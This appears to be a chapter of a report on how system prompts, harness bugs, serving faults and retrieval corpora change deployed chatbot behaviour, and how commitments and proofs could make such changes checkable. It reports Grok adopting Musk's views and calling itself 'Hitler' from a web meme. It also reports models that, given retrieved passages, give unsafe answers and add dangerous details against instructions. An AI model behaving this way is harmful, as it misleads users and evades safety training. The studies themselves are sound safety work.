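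xAI did keep using the repository for a while. When Grok 4 turned out to search the web for its own surname and find the "MechaHitler" meme, xAI changed the prompt and posted the edit, as Willison (2025) reported on July 15. Later the updates seem to have stopped. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, lists it as a year old with no change in the last six months. Perhaps xAI left its prompts alone all that time, but after the summer of 2025 it seems more likely that it stopped publishing the changes.

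The Future of Life Institute reviewed eight developers in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI disclosed the system prompts of their leading products (*Indicator System Prompt Transparency*, 2025). Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps, with a log of changes, but the published versions omit tool descriptions and do not apply to its API.

Even the complete system prompt would not rule out other causes of a change in Grok's behavior. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or an adjustment of the output. A weight-lineage record, combined with evidence of which weights xAI was serving, could have shown whether xAI had retrained the model.

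### Is the published prompt the one in use?

A reader of the repository cannot tell whether the published prompt is the one in use. Asking the chatbot is unreliable, and some operators instruct their models to keep the prompt confidential. Publishing the prompt can make the chatbot's answer even less reliable, because it may come from the public copy. When Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, printed parts of a prompt, Willison pointed out that it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

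An outsider could instead run the published prompt through xAI's API and compare the replies with those on X. This would probably have revealed the July fault. It would be much less likely to reveal a prompt line that affects replies only on rare subjects, because replies also vary with chance, search results and the thread.

A commitment to the prompt, c_s = Commit(s), would help with part of this. If xAI published c_s with a date whenever it changed s, it could not later substitute a different text in the history. A company that wants to keep its prompt secret could do the same, and outsiders would at least learn when it changed. But the commitment alone is no evidence that the servers use s. In July, the input was in effect

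x = T(s ‖ a, h, m)

where a stands for the eleven appended lines. Commit(s) would have stayed the same for all 16 hours.

The commitment therefore has to cover the instructions as the harness finally assembles them, s ‖ a, separately from h and m, which differ with every request. It also has to come with a proof or a hardware attestation that the model received this text. With both, xAI or anyone else who was checking would have seen an unfamiliar value around 11 PM on July 7, though the value would not have shown that the new lines were harmful. A simpler control might have been enough for the May incident. If the servers had rejected any prompt without a second person's signature, one employee could not have bypassed review and changed the prompt alone.

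### How much prompts change, and how much they don't

The incidents show that a few lines of a system prompt can have drastic effects, but they are extreme cases. The New York Times tested Grok's prompts more systematically for its article "How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image". According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used at some point. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, which included an instruction to be politically incorrect, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

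According to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right by July 11, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues. So the prompts had large effects, but Musk could not control those effects precisely. A version of Grok for businesses, which did not have these instructions, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

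The test isolates the prompt's effect only if the reporters used the same weights throughout, and xAI released Grok 4 in the middle of the period. xAI may also have added its own text to the API requests. By November 2025, its repository included a prefix that the company injects into requests to its API models.

Neumann and colleagues compared prompts under tighter control, with six commercial models from 2024 and 50 demographic descriptions, such as "Christian" or "socialist". They told a model who its user was, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and asked it to write about each of the 50 groups. A separate program scored the negativity n_(i,j) of the text about group j for user i. For each group they took the range

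B_j = max_i n_(i,j) − min_i n_(i,j)

and averaged it over all groups. If the user's identity made no difference, the average would be zero. It was higher with the identity in the system prompt for five of the six models. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and practically absent for GPT-4o mini, at −0.003. Told in the system prompt that its user was a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists help to perpetuate inequality. When the user's message contained this information, it described centrists neutrally.

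Neumann and colleagues attribute the difference to where the information was placed, but the wording of the two prompts differed too. The system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message contained only "I am" and the description. The extra instruction could easily explain the hostile portrait of centrists. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of position, but good evidence that two sentences in a system prompt can change how a model describes people.

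The effect also appeared in the models' decisions. The researchers had the models rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. In a scenario about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user's message identified the user as Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt did. Only B and C swapped order, which is one of the six possible pairs, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. For most of the models, the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than the user's message did.

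Neither study compares the effect of a prompt with the effect of choosing another model. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) provide data for this comparison in *HumanAgencyBench*, a benchmark that measures six ways an assistant can support a user's control over their own life, such as asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. In a robustness study, they ran 600 tests on nine models from 2026 under four conditions: no system prompt, a standard "helpful assistant" prompt, a prompt asking the model to support the user's autonomy, and a prompt asking it to follow requests directly without unnecessary caveats or questions. Another model, o3, graded the answers.

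| Model (score in %) | No prompt | Helpful | Autonomy | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 72.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.3 | 69.1 | 83.2 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.2 | 47.7 | 56.7 | 35.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 50.6 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.6 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5 | 34.1 | 38.9 | 29.9 |
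| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 41.3 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30.9 | 30.3 | 43.1 | 28.6 |

Every model scored highest with the autonomy prompt and lowest with the direct prompt. The difference between the two ranged from 6.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 21.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet both Claude models scored at least 21.4 points higher than all the others in every condition. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the prompt shifts absolute scores but does not remove the gap between the leading models and the rest.

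This is evidence that weights matter, but how much depends on which models are compared. The choice of model accounts for about 89% of the variance in the 36 scores, the prompt for 10%, and combinations of the two for 1%. Without the two Claude models, the shares are about 47%, 48% and 5%, so the prompt mattered as much as the model among the other seven. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GLM-5.1 by 6.1 points with the autonomy prompt but lost by 4.1 with the direct one. The model's share may also include a little more than the effect of the weights, since a provider can add hidden instructions to API requests.

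Averages over the six behaviors also obscure large differences between them. The gap between the two opposed prompts averaged 30.1 points for leaving important decisions to the user, reaching 51.4 for DeepSeek V3.2, but only 2.8 points for correcting misinformation. This is partly because the autonomy prompt explicitly mentions important decisions but not misinformation. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the scores therefore partly measure obedience to the prompt. The tests also use only single messages, so a benchmark of this kind would probably have missed Grok's failure in July, which depended on what other people had already written in the thread.

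## Claude Code in spring 2026: three product changes mistaken for a worse model

Earlier turns of a conversation matter even more to a coding agent, which works over many turns and builds on what it has already tried. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files, runs tests and reacts to the results. In March and April 2026, many of its users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's April 23 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The weights had stayed the same, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

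### What the harness sends

A model remembers nothing between calls, so a coding agent's harness has to send everything relevant each time. On turn t of a session, the input is

x_t = T(s, u_1, r_1, a_1, …, u_(t−1), r_(t−1), a_(t−1), u_t)

where T is the chat template and s the system prompt. For each turn i, u_i is the user's message, r_i is the model's reasoning, and a_i contains its tool calls, their results and its reply. The harness also sends an effort setting e, which influences how long the model reasons before it acts.

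Harness changes can also help. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes harness and prompt work that raised Claude's performance well above the baseline. In an internal Anthropic test of search agents, clearing old material from the context improved performance by 29%.

### Three changes in seven weeks

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks and was much faster. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog inside the product, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default. On April 7, Anthropic reversed the decision.

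*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested the effect of such a setting on three later models from the Claude 5.5 family. Haiku made a median of 7.5 tool calls per review at high effort and 4 at medium, while Opus made the same median number at both. Between low and high effort, Opus's reviews of the same patch differed by a median of 1,710 output tokens (words or word fragments) and two tool calls. These are not the models that Anthropic changed in March, so the size of the effects may not carry over. But the results suggest that changing from high to medium effort can nearly halve one model's checking while hardly affecting another's.

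In the postmortem, Anthropic writes that it will "never intentionally degrade our models". This is consistent with the March change only if "models" means the weights and the API, because Anthropic knew that medium effort would lower quality somewhat for Claude Code users and judged the speed worth it.

The second change, on March 26, was a bug. The harness normally keeps a model's reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can later refer to its reasons for an edit. Anthropic's servers also cache a processed copy of each recent input, so they don't have to process that text again if the next request begins with it. The copy expires after a long pause, and the servers then have to process the whole session again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, quoted by InfoQ, gave the extreme case of a 900,000-token session, in which one message sent after an hour's pause would use a large part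 of a subscriber's allowance.

Anthropic therefore decided to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The new code removed it on every turn for the rest of the session. From then on the input was

x_t = T(s, u_1, a_1, …, u_(t−1), r_(t−1), a_(t−1), u_t)

so the model received a full list of its past actions but only the latest reasoning behind them. Suppose a user came back on turn 21. By turn 25, the model should have had at least its reasoning from turns 21 to 24, and it had only that from turn 24. A user who sent a message while a tool was running started a new turn, which removed even the reasoning for the work in progress. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

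The change was meant to make long sessions cheaper to resume, but the bug probably also made sessions more expensive. Removing earlier text changes the input from that point on, so the cached copy no longer matches. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly. The company fixed the bug on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. Because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, the line told it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

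A plausible reason that a limit on wordiness would make code worse is that everything a model writes becomes part of its later input, so the text between tool calls can serve as working notes. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems.

### Why the causes were hard to find

Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. The length limit affected everyone on three models for four days. The caching bug affected only people who had left a session idle, and the lower effort affected only those who kept the default. Only the lower effort and the caching bug were active at the same time, from March 26 to April 7, although InfoQ's headline calls the changes overlapping. Between April 10 and April 16, an up-to-date copy of Claude Code had none of the three problems, so any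 complaints from that week must have come from older copies, other causes or chance.

The caching bug was hard for Anthropic's staff to notice, partly because many of them used internal builds. A server experiment that ran only inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. The code had also passed human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that every harmful change it documented in another coding agent, Qwen Code, had also passed that project's automated checks.

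Small losses are also hard to measure. Suppose a model solves 80% of the n tasks in a benchmark, and a team runs it once with the old prompt and once with the new one. The standard error of the difference is about

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n)

which is 2.5 percentage points for 500 tasks. A real drop of three points would often look like noise, and the team would need about 1,400 tasks to put it two standard errors from zero. (Comparing the runs task by task would help somewhat.) Anthropic's 3% figure has a related weakness. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give its size, and it picked this result out of a larger set, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Because the drop appeared with two models, it is less likely to be pure chance.

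One user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. This shift is consistent with both the lower effort and the caching bug, so the audit was good evidence of a change but much weaker evidence of its cause.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic announced the following controls:

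- More employees will use the exact public build of Claude Code.
- Its internal code-review tool will have access to more of the relevant repositories.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with further tests of individual lines and better tools for auditing edits.
- Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might reduce intelligence will get a longer trial period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout.
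- Anthropic will explain product decisions on a dedicated X account and on GitHub.

The evidence for the second control is a small experiment in which Anthropic ran its review tool on the code that had introduced the caching bug. With enough repositories for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which code was faulty, and it did not report how many false alarms the tool would raise on harmless code.

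A gradual rollout would probably have helped most. If half the users have a change and half don't, a company can compare the two groups in the same week instead of guessing what normal feedback looks like. The drawback is that two people using the same model and product may have different prompts for a while.

None of these controls gives outsiders a record they can check. One commenter quoted by InfoQ asked Anthropic at least to tell users when the system prompt changes. A Reddit user claimed that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, and built a workaround. InfoQ takes the workaround's success as evidence for Anthropic's diagnosis, but it is weak evidence because the workaround countered five habits at once and the user ran no controlled comparison. The phrases the user objected to, such as "short and concise", differ from the line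 Anthropic withdrew, so both accounts could be true. A dated public history of the prompt would have shown which instructions were still there.

### The serving faults of 2025

Anthropic had faced similar complaints in 2024, when users reported that Claude 3 had declined since its launch. Jason D. Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a post that Willison reproduced, that the model file "never changes" and that every server ran exactly the same software. By August 2025, the servers no longer all ran exactly the same software.

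*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, September 17, 2025) describes faults in the software that runs the models. The first began on August 5, when the routing software sent about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version with a much longer context. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load sent many more requests there, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one message went to the wrong servers, the user's next messages tended to go there too, so some people had a bad week while others noticed nothing.

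On August 25, a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, caused the second fault. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English replies and syntax errors in code.

The third fault affected how the software chooses each token. The model gives every candidate i a probability p_i. The software then forms a set S of the most probable candidates, enough to reach a total of, say, 0.99, and draws from S with probability

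P(i) = p_i / Σ_(j∈S) p_j

Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and under some conditions it returned completely wrong results. For example, the right token might have a probability of 0.90 and two poor ones 0.06 and 0.04. If the method drops the right token, the software chooses the 0.06 token 60% of the time and the 0.04 token the rest of the time, so the reply is wrong even though the weights produced the right probabilities.

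A workaround from December 2024, written for a different symptom, had been hiding this fault. Engineers removed it in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Removing it exposed a deeper error in the compiler that turns source code into instructions for the TPUs. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the error could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

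Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident page for these faults, listed two of them on September 9, eight days before the postmortem described three. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the live systems. The promised measures did not prevent the problems of the following spring, which arose in the product and did not affect the API.

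### Which record would have exposed each fault

None of the six changes would have altered the weight-lineage records of the affected models. Other records would have been better at revealing the changes, but a record can reveal a change without showing that it did harm.

| Change | Record that would have shown it | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Commitment to settings | Tests at both effort levels |
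| Reasoning removed on every turn | Log of what the model received | Repeated removals in one session |
| Length limit | Commitment to the system prompt | A broader set of evaluations |
| Requests on the wrong servers | Log of which server handled each request | Comparison of the two groups of servers |
| Faulty TPU setting | Commitment to server settings | A test for stray characters |
| Faulty choice of tokens | Commitment to the compiled program | Recomputing a sample of replies |

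A commitment to settings would have covered the change to lower effort, but it would have added little to the dialog users had already seen. Publishing the plain value would be simpler, since there is no reason to hide the word "medium". A record of the prompt would have been more useful for the length limit, because Opus 4.7 came out the same day, April 16. Anyone with only the weight-lineage record would have seen a new model and naturally blamed its weights.

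A list of approved components would not have revealed the routing fault. Both groups of servers belonged to Anthropic and both configurations were presumably in its records, so the error lay in which requests went to which servers. A dated list of changes might have helped Anthropic connect the jump in complaints on August 29 with that day's change to the load balancing. McAllister reports that Anthropic did not at first make that connection.

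The caching bug is the hardest case for anyone who wants to extend provenance records to software. Suppose Anthropic had published a commitment to the harness code with every release. On March 26, the record would have accurately listed a new version with valid signatures, and a user could have confirmed that the installed copy was the official one, but the official copy had the bug. Publishing the code itself would have helped only if a reader had spotted what Anthropic's reviewers missed. That is a lot to ask of outsiders, since Claude now writes roughly 90% of Claude Code and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own account, nobody has a complete picture of the codebase.

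Once people suspected a fault, users could have used the record to go back to an earlier version, compare the results and narrow the search to one release. To notice the fault in the first place, someone needed to see what the model was receiving, and the user's own copy of the conversation would not have shown that. Anthropic's *Context editing*, which documents the feature the harness used, explains that the server removes the reasoning just before the input reaches the model, while the user's software keeps the full history. Session files like those Laurenzo audited could therefore contain reasoning that the model never got back.

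According to Anthropic's developer documentation, however, the API's response includes a count of the turns whose reasoning the server has removed. After a long pause, the count should have been above zero once and then returned to zero, but with the bug it stayed above zero on every turn. A program could have watched for this without access to anything users wrote, which would have avoided the privacy problem of 2025. But the program would have needed to know the intended rule for each model, because keeping only the last turn's reasoning was a fault in Opus 4.6 but is the documented default for Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5.

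## Retrieved documents: the same model with and without a corpus

Retrieval adds passages from a document collection, called the retrieval corpus, to a model's input. Companies use it to give a model recent or private facts without retraining it. The corpus can change every hour while the weights stay fixed. Experiments suggest that even harmless passages can make a model answer questions it would otherwise refuse.

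### How retrieval works

The operator prepares the corpus in advance. A program splits each document into passages, often one paragraph long. In many systems, an embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The operator stores the vectors in an index.

When a question q arrives, the same embedding model E turns it into a vector, and the software ranks the passages by similarity. A common measure for a passage d is

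score(q, d) = E(q)·E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Comparing the question with every passage would be slow in a large corpus, so most indexes let the software check only a promising part and accept an approximate result. Some systems also run the top candidates through a second model, a reranker, which scores each passage together with the question. The harness then puts the best k passages into the prompt. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the reply as

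r = G(i ⊕ D_k ⊕ q)

where G is the language model, i an instruction such as "use only these documents", D_k the k passages, and ⊕ the template that joins them. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.)

The embedding model and the reranker have weights of their own, which the language model's lineage record doesn't cover. They can be large. The index in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) uses Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. They also affect the answers. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) paired several retrievers with several research agents and found that stronger retrievers made the final answers more accurate. BM25, an older ranking method, has no learned weights. It scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more influence.

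### Harmless passages and unsafe answers

An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without retrieval and then with the five best passages that BM25 found among 20.5 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia. The safety classifier Llama Guard 2 labeled each reply safe or unsafe. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and those replies spread from 7 of the 16 risk categories to all 16.

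An obvious explanation is that Wikipedia contains some dangerous material. An and colleagues tested this by classifying each retrieved set of five passages as harmless or harmful.

| Model (unsafe replies in %) | No retrieval | Harmless passages | At least one harmful passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
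| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Harmful passages had the larger effect, but only 5.3% of the sets contained any. For Llama-3-8B the total breaks down as

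0.947 × 7.9 + 0.053 × 31.5 ≈ 7.5 + 1.7 = 9.2

so about four in five of its unsafe replies followed harmless passages.

An and colleagues read a sample of these replies and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added dangerous details from its own training, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training covers direct questions better than requests to summarize sources, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Gemma-7B's good result is misleading because the model was bad at the task. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions even though the answer was in the passages.

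The experiment has two weaknesses. An and colleagues counted a passage as harmful only if two judge models both flagged it, so some "harmless" sets may have contained part of the answer. The instruction also changed with the documents. A second version, which also allowed the model to use its own knowledge, gave nearly the same results, but both versions told the model to work from documents. The table therefore shows the effect of the whole retrieval setup, and the passages may not account for all of it.

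### Later tests

To address the first weakness, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, wrote harmful questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. They tested five small open models on them under four conditions: no documents, documents including the one with the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models gave unsafe replies most often when the documents included the answer. Ministral-3-8B answered 26.0% of the harmful questions correctly without documents and 90.7% with the article containing the answer.

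Documents on the same topic had much less effect. Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to roughly their original rate of unsafe replies or lower, Phi-4 stayed slightly above its original rate, and only Qwen-2.5-7B remained clearly worse. Every model was safer with random documents than with none, partly because the models replied that the documents lacked the information. So length alone doesn't seem to be the cause, and An and colleagues' finding on harmless passages looks less general than their table suggests.

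The results in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) are fairly consistent with the previous study's. In both, harmless pages on a dangerous topic can weaken a model's refusals, and how much depends heavily on the model. The 2026 paper had eight open models fetch web pages that argued against the harmful act in the request, such as safety warnings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average harmfulness of replies rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.25 with one. Calculated from the published scores, the average increase was 0.70 for the four models that were versions of Qwen2.5 and 0.20 for the other four, and Gemma-3-12B showed no increase.

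Nawal and colleagues also varied whether the harmful request came before or after the model fetched the page. The average score was 2.66 when the harmful request came first, and 2.44 when the model fetched the same page for an innocent request and then received the harmful one. The weights and the document were identical in both conditions, so a complete record of them would not show this difference, which comes from the harness.

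The size of the corpus may matter less than having one at all. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. Averaged over the five models and two sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate was 90% without retrieval, 71% with Wikipedia and 69% with the web. Nearly all of the drop came with adding Wikipedia, although Yu and colleagues describe a steady decline as access widens. The Wikipedia and web agents were built with the same software, but as in the other studies, the bare models lacked that software and its prompts.

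There is little evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. Nawal and colleagues tested six closed models, and the versions they name are from older generations. Pages arguing against the harmful act raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, and those of two Gemini Flash models by 0.39 and 0.61. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the most robust model in An and colleagues' experiment. The effect may well be small in today's best models, but a company that deploys a small open model with a corpus should expect it and test for it.

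### Grok 4's surname

In July 2025, Grok 4 gave a bad answer drawn from the open web when users asked for its surname. It has none, so it searched the web and relied on the "MechaHitler" meme. According to Techedt's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025), Grok 4 Heavy answered "Hitler". One user's post on July 13 showed the surname and no other text.

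The meme was probably too recent to be in the model's training data. The same weights would presumably have given a different answer two weeks earlier, before the meme existed. Other people's jokes and news reports about Grok's failure had since entered the corpus it searched.

xAI could not edit the web, so it edited the system prompt. The new lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces, told Grok that on questions about its own identity or preferences "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and that it should avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added "even when asked". A second line dealt with a related fault. Asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 had looked up what Musk or xAI had said and adopted their view, and the new prompt told it to reason independently.

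This was a reasonable but broad emergency measure. A user who asks Grok about accurate reporting on Grok's behavior may now get an answer that the model generates without using outside sources. The change also covers only one subject, and the web contains false memes about many others.

### Committing to a corpus

An operator that owns its corpus can commit to it with a Merkle tree, the structure that Akgül and colleagues used for training examples. Suppose the bank's help pages consist of four passages: opening hours (p_1), card terms (p_2), the fee for withdrawing cash abroad (p_3) and instructions for blocking a card (p_4). The bank hashes each passage, so that h_1 = H(p_1) and so on, and then hashes the results in pairs:

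h_12 = H(h_1 ‖ h_2)

h_34 = H(h_3 ‖ h_4)

root = H(h_12 ‖ h_34)

The bank publishes only the root. To prove later that the fee passage belonged to the corpus, it gives the customer p_3, h_4 and h_12. The customer computes h_3 from the passage, then h_34 from h_3 and h_4, then the root from h_12 and h_34, and compares the result with the published value. If anyone has changed "2%" to "3%", the values won't match. The customer learns nothing about the other three passages, provided the bank mixed a random number into each hash.

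The proof grows slowly with the corpus. For the 20.5 million paragraphs in An and colleagues' experiment, it would need 25 hashes, or 800 bytes at the usual 32 bytes per hash.

A passage can be in the tree and still be wrong. Last year's price list, which the bank's employee uploaded by mistake, would have a valid proof. If the bank published a new dated root at every update, and each reply included the current root, the bank could show that the corpus contained 2% one week and 3% the next, and look up who had changed it in between.

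A corpus that changes hourly would produce 8,760 roots a year, which take up less than 300 kilobytes. Keeping the old passages takes more storage, but the roots are of little use without them because nobody can recover a text from its hash.

*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search service that publishes a commitment to each snapshot of its index. The index needs extra preparation so that the service can later prove its searches. For 8.8 million web passages, on a server with 256 processor cores, this took 59 minutes in the more accurate of two settings and 11 minutes in the less accurate one. The more accurate setting would barely allow hourly snapshots. The commitments don't show which snapshot is current. *V3DB* leaves that to a signed bulletin or a transparency log, a public list to which entries can only be added.

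### Proving the search

A Merkle proof shows that a passage was in the corpus, but the provider could still have chosen a convenient passage over better ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a provider might do this to save computation, hide unfavourable items about a sponsor, or keep using an old index. If the corpus isn't secret, the provider can send the customer every entry that the search visited, with Merkle proofs, and the customer can repeat the search. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.61 MB of data for this method on vectors of 3,072 numbers. The paper's improved method replaces the raw vectors with short commitments and cuts the transfer time by up to 99.2%.

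For a secret corpus, several groups published zero-knowledge proofs of vector search in 2026. Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, state what such a proof has to establish:

R = Search(q, I) and c = Commit(I)

Here q is the question's vector, I is the secret index, c is the published commitment to that index, and R is the result. The customer learns R and can check that the provider ran the agreed search on the committed index.

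V3DB sorts the vectors into lists around central points. For each question, it measures the distance to every central point, picks the nearest lists, prepares tables for scoring their compressed entries, scores every entry and returns the best. The number of steps is fixed, which makes the search easier to prove. With a million vectors of 128 numbers each, a proof took 6.4 seconds in the faster setting and 29 seconds in the more accurate one. With vectors of 960 numbers, the more accurate setting took 264 seconds. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest producing a proof only when a customer disputes a result. Checking a proof took about a hundredth of a second in their tests, but producing one needed 447 GiB of memory in the largest test.

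Besides being slow, V3DB put the true nearest vector first for only about half of the questions on the collection of 128-number vectors, even in its accurate setting. The same search without proofs did hardly better, so the weakness lies mainly in the search method. Atlas, by Avramov and colleagues, instead proves a search through a graph that links neighboring vectors, the method many large systems use. It needed 0.8 seconds for the same million vectors and 2.0 seconds for 100 million. The proof for the smaller collection was 16.5 kB, and the customer could check it in 40 milliseconds. At these speeds a provider could prove a sizeable share of its searches, though two seconds would still be a noticeable delay in a chat.

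*VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a search that scores full vectors, whereas V3DB scores compressed ones. *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also proves a graph search, but according to Avramov and colleagues, its proof reveals how many steps the search took at each level of the graph.

Gaps remain before and after the search. Qiu and colleagues take the question's vector as given, so a provider could alter the question before embedding it. Avramov and colleagues don't prove that the index is well formed, so a provider could store an unwelcome passage with the wrong vector. No sensible question would find the passage, and every proof would still verify. After the search, someone would have to prove that the model received the passages and computed the reply from them. Namazi and colleagues' proofs don't show this, because they tie a reply to training data. Avramov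 and colleagues propose combining their system with a proof of inference.

Most operators don't need proofs of search to find their own mistakes. The bank could log the passages used for each reply, with their dates, and find the old price list in the log when the first customer complained. Proofs of search are worth using when the customer has reason to distrust the provider and the provider has reason to keep the index secret, as with a commercial patent database.

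### The open web

Nobody can commit to the contents of the web in advance, because no operator holds a copy of all of it. Researchers who need repeatable tests use a frozen corpus instead. *CAFE* (2026) explains that live search makes controlled evaluation difficult, and BrowseComp-Plus replaces it with a fixed collection, which contains 100,195 documents according to *CORE* (2026). Researchers can then compare agents on the same documents, but users run those agents on the live web.

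The operator of a live product can log each passage as it arrives, with its address, the time, a hash of the text and, preferably, the text itself. A hash alone is enough only as long as someone still has the same version of the page. The log can't show which pages the search engine ranked lower or left out, and unless the website also signs its pages, outsiders have to trust the operator that the page contained those words. Such a log would have been enough in the case of Grok's surname, because it would have listed the page with the meme beside the answer, and users could have checked xAI's explanation themselves.

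## Tools: when the code an agent calls changes under it

The web search that led Grok 4 to the "MechaHitler" meme was a tool, meaning outside software that a model can call while it works on a reply. A search only returns text, but other tools send emails, edit files or delete records, so a change to one of them can alter what a system does even when its replies stay the same.

### How a model calls a tool

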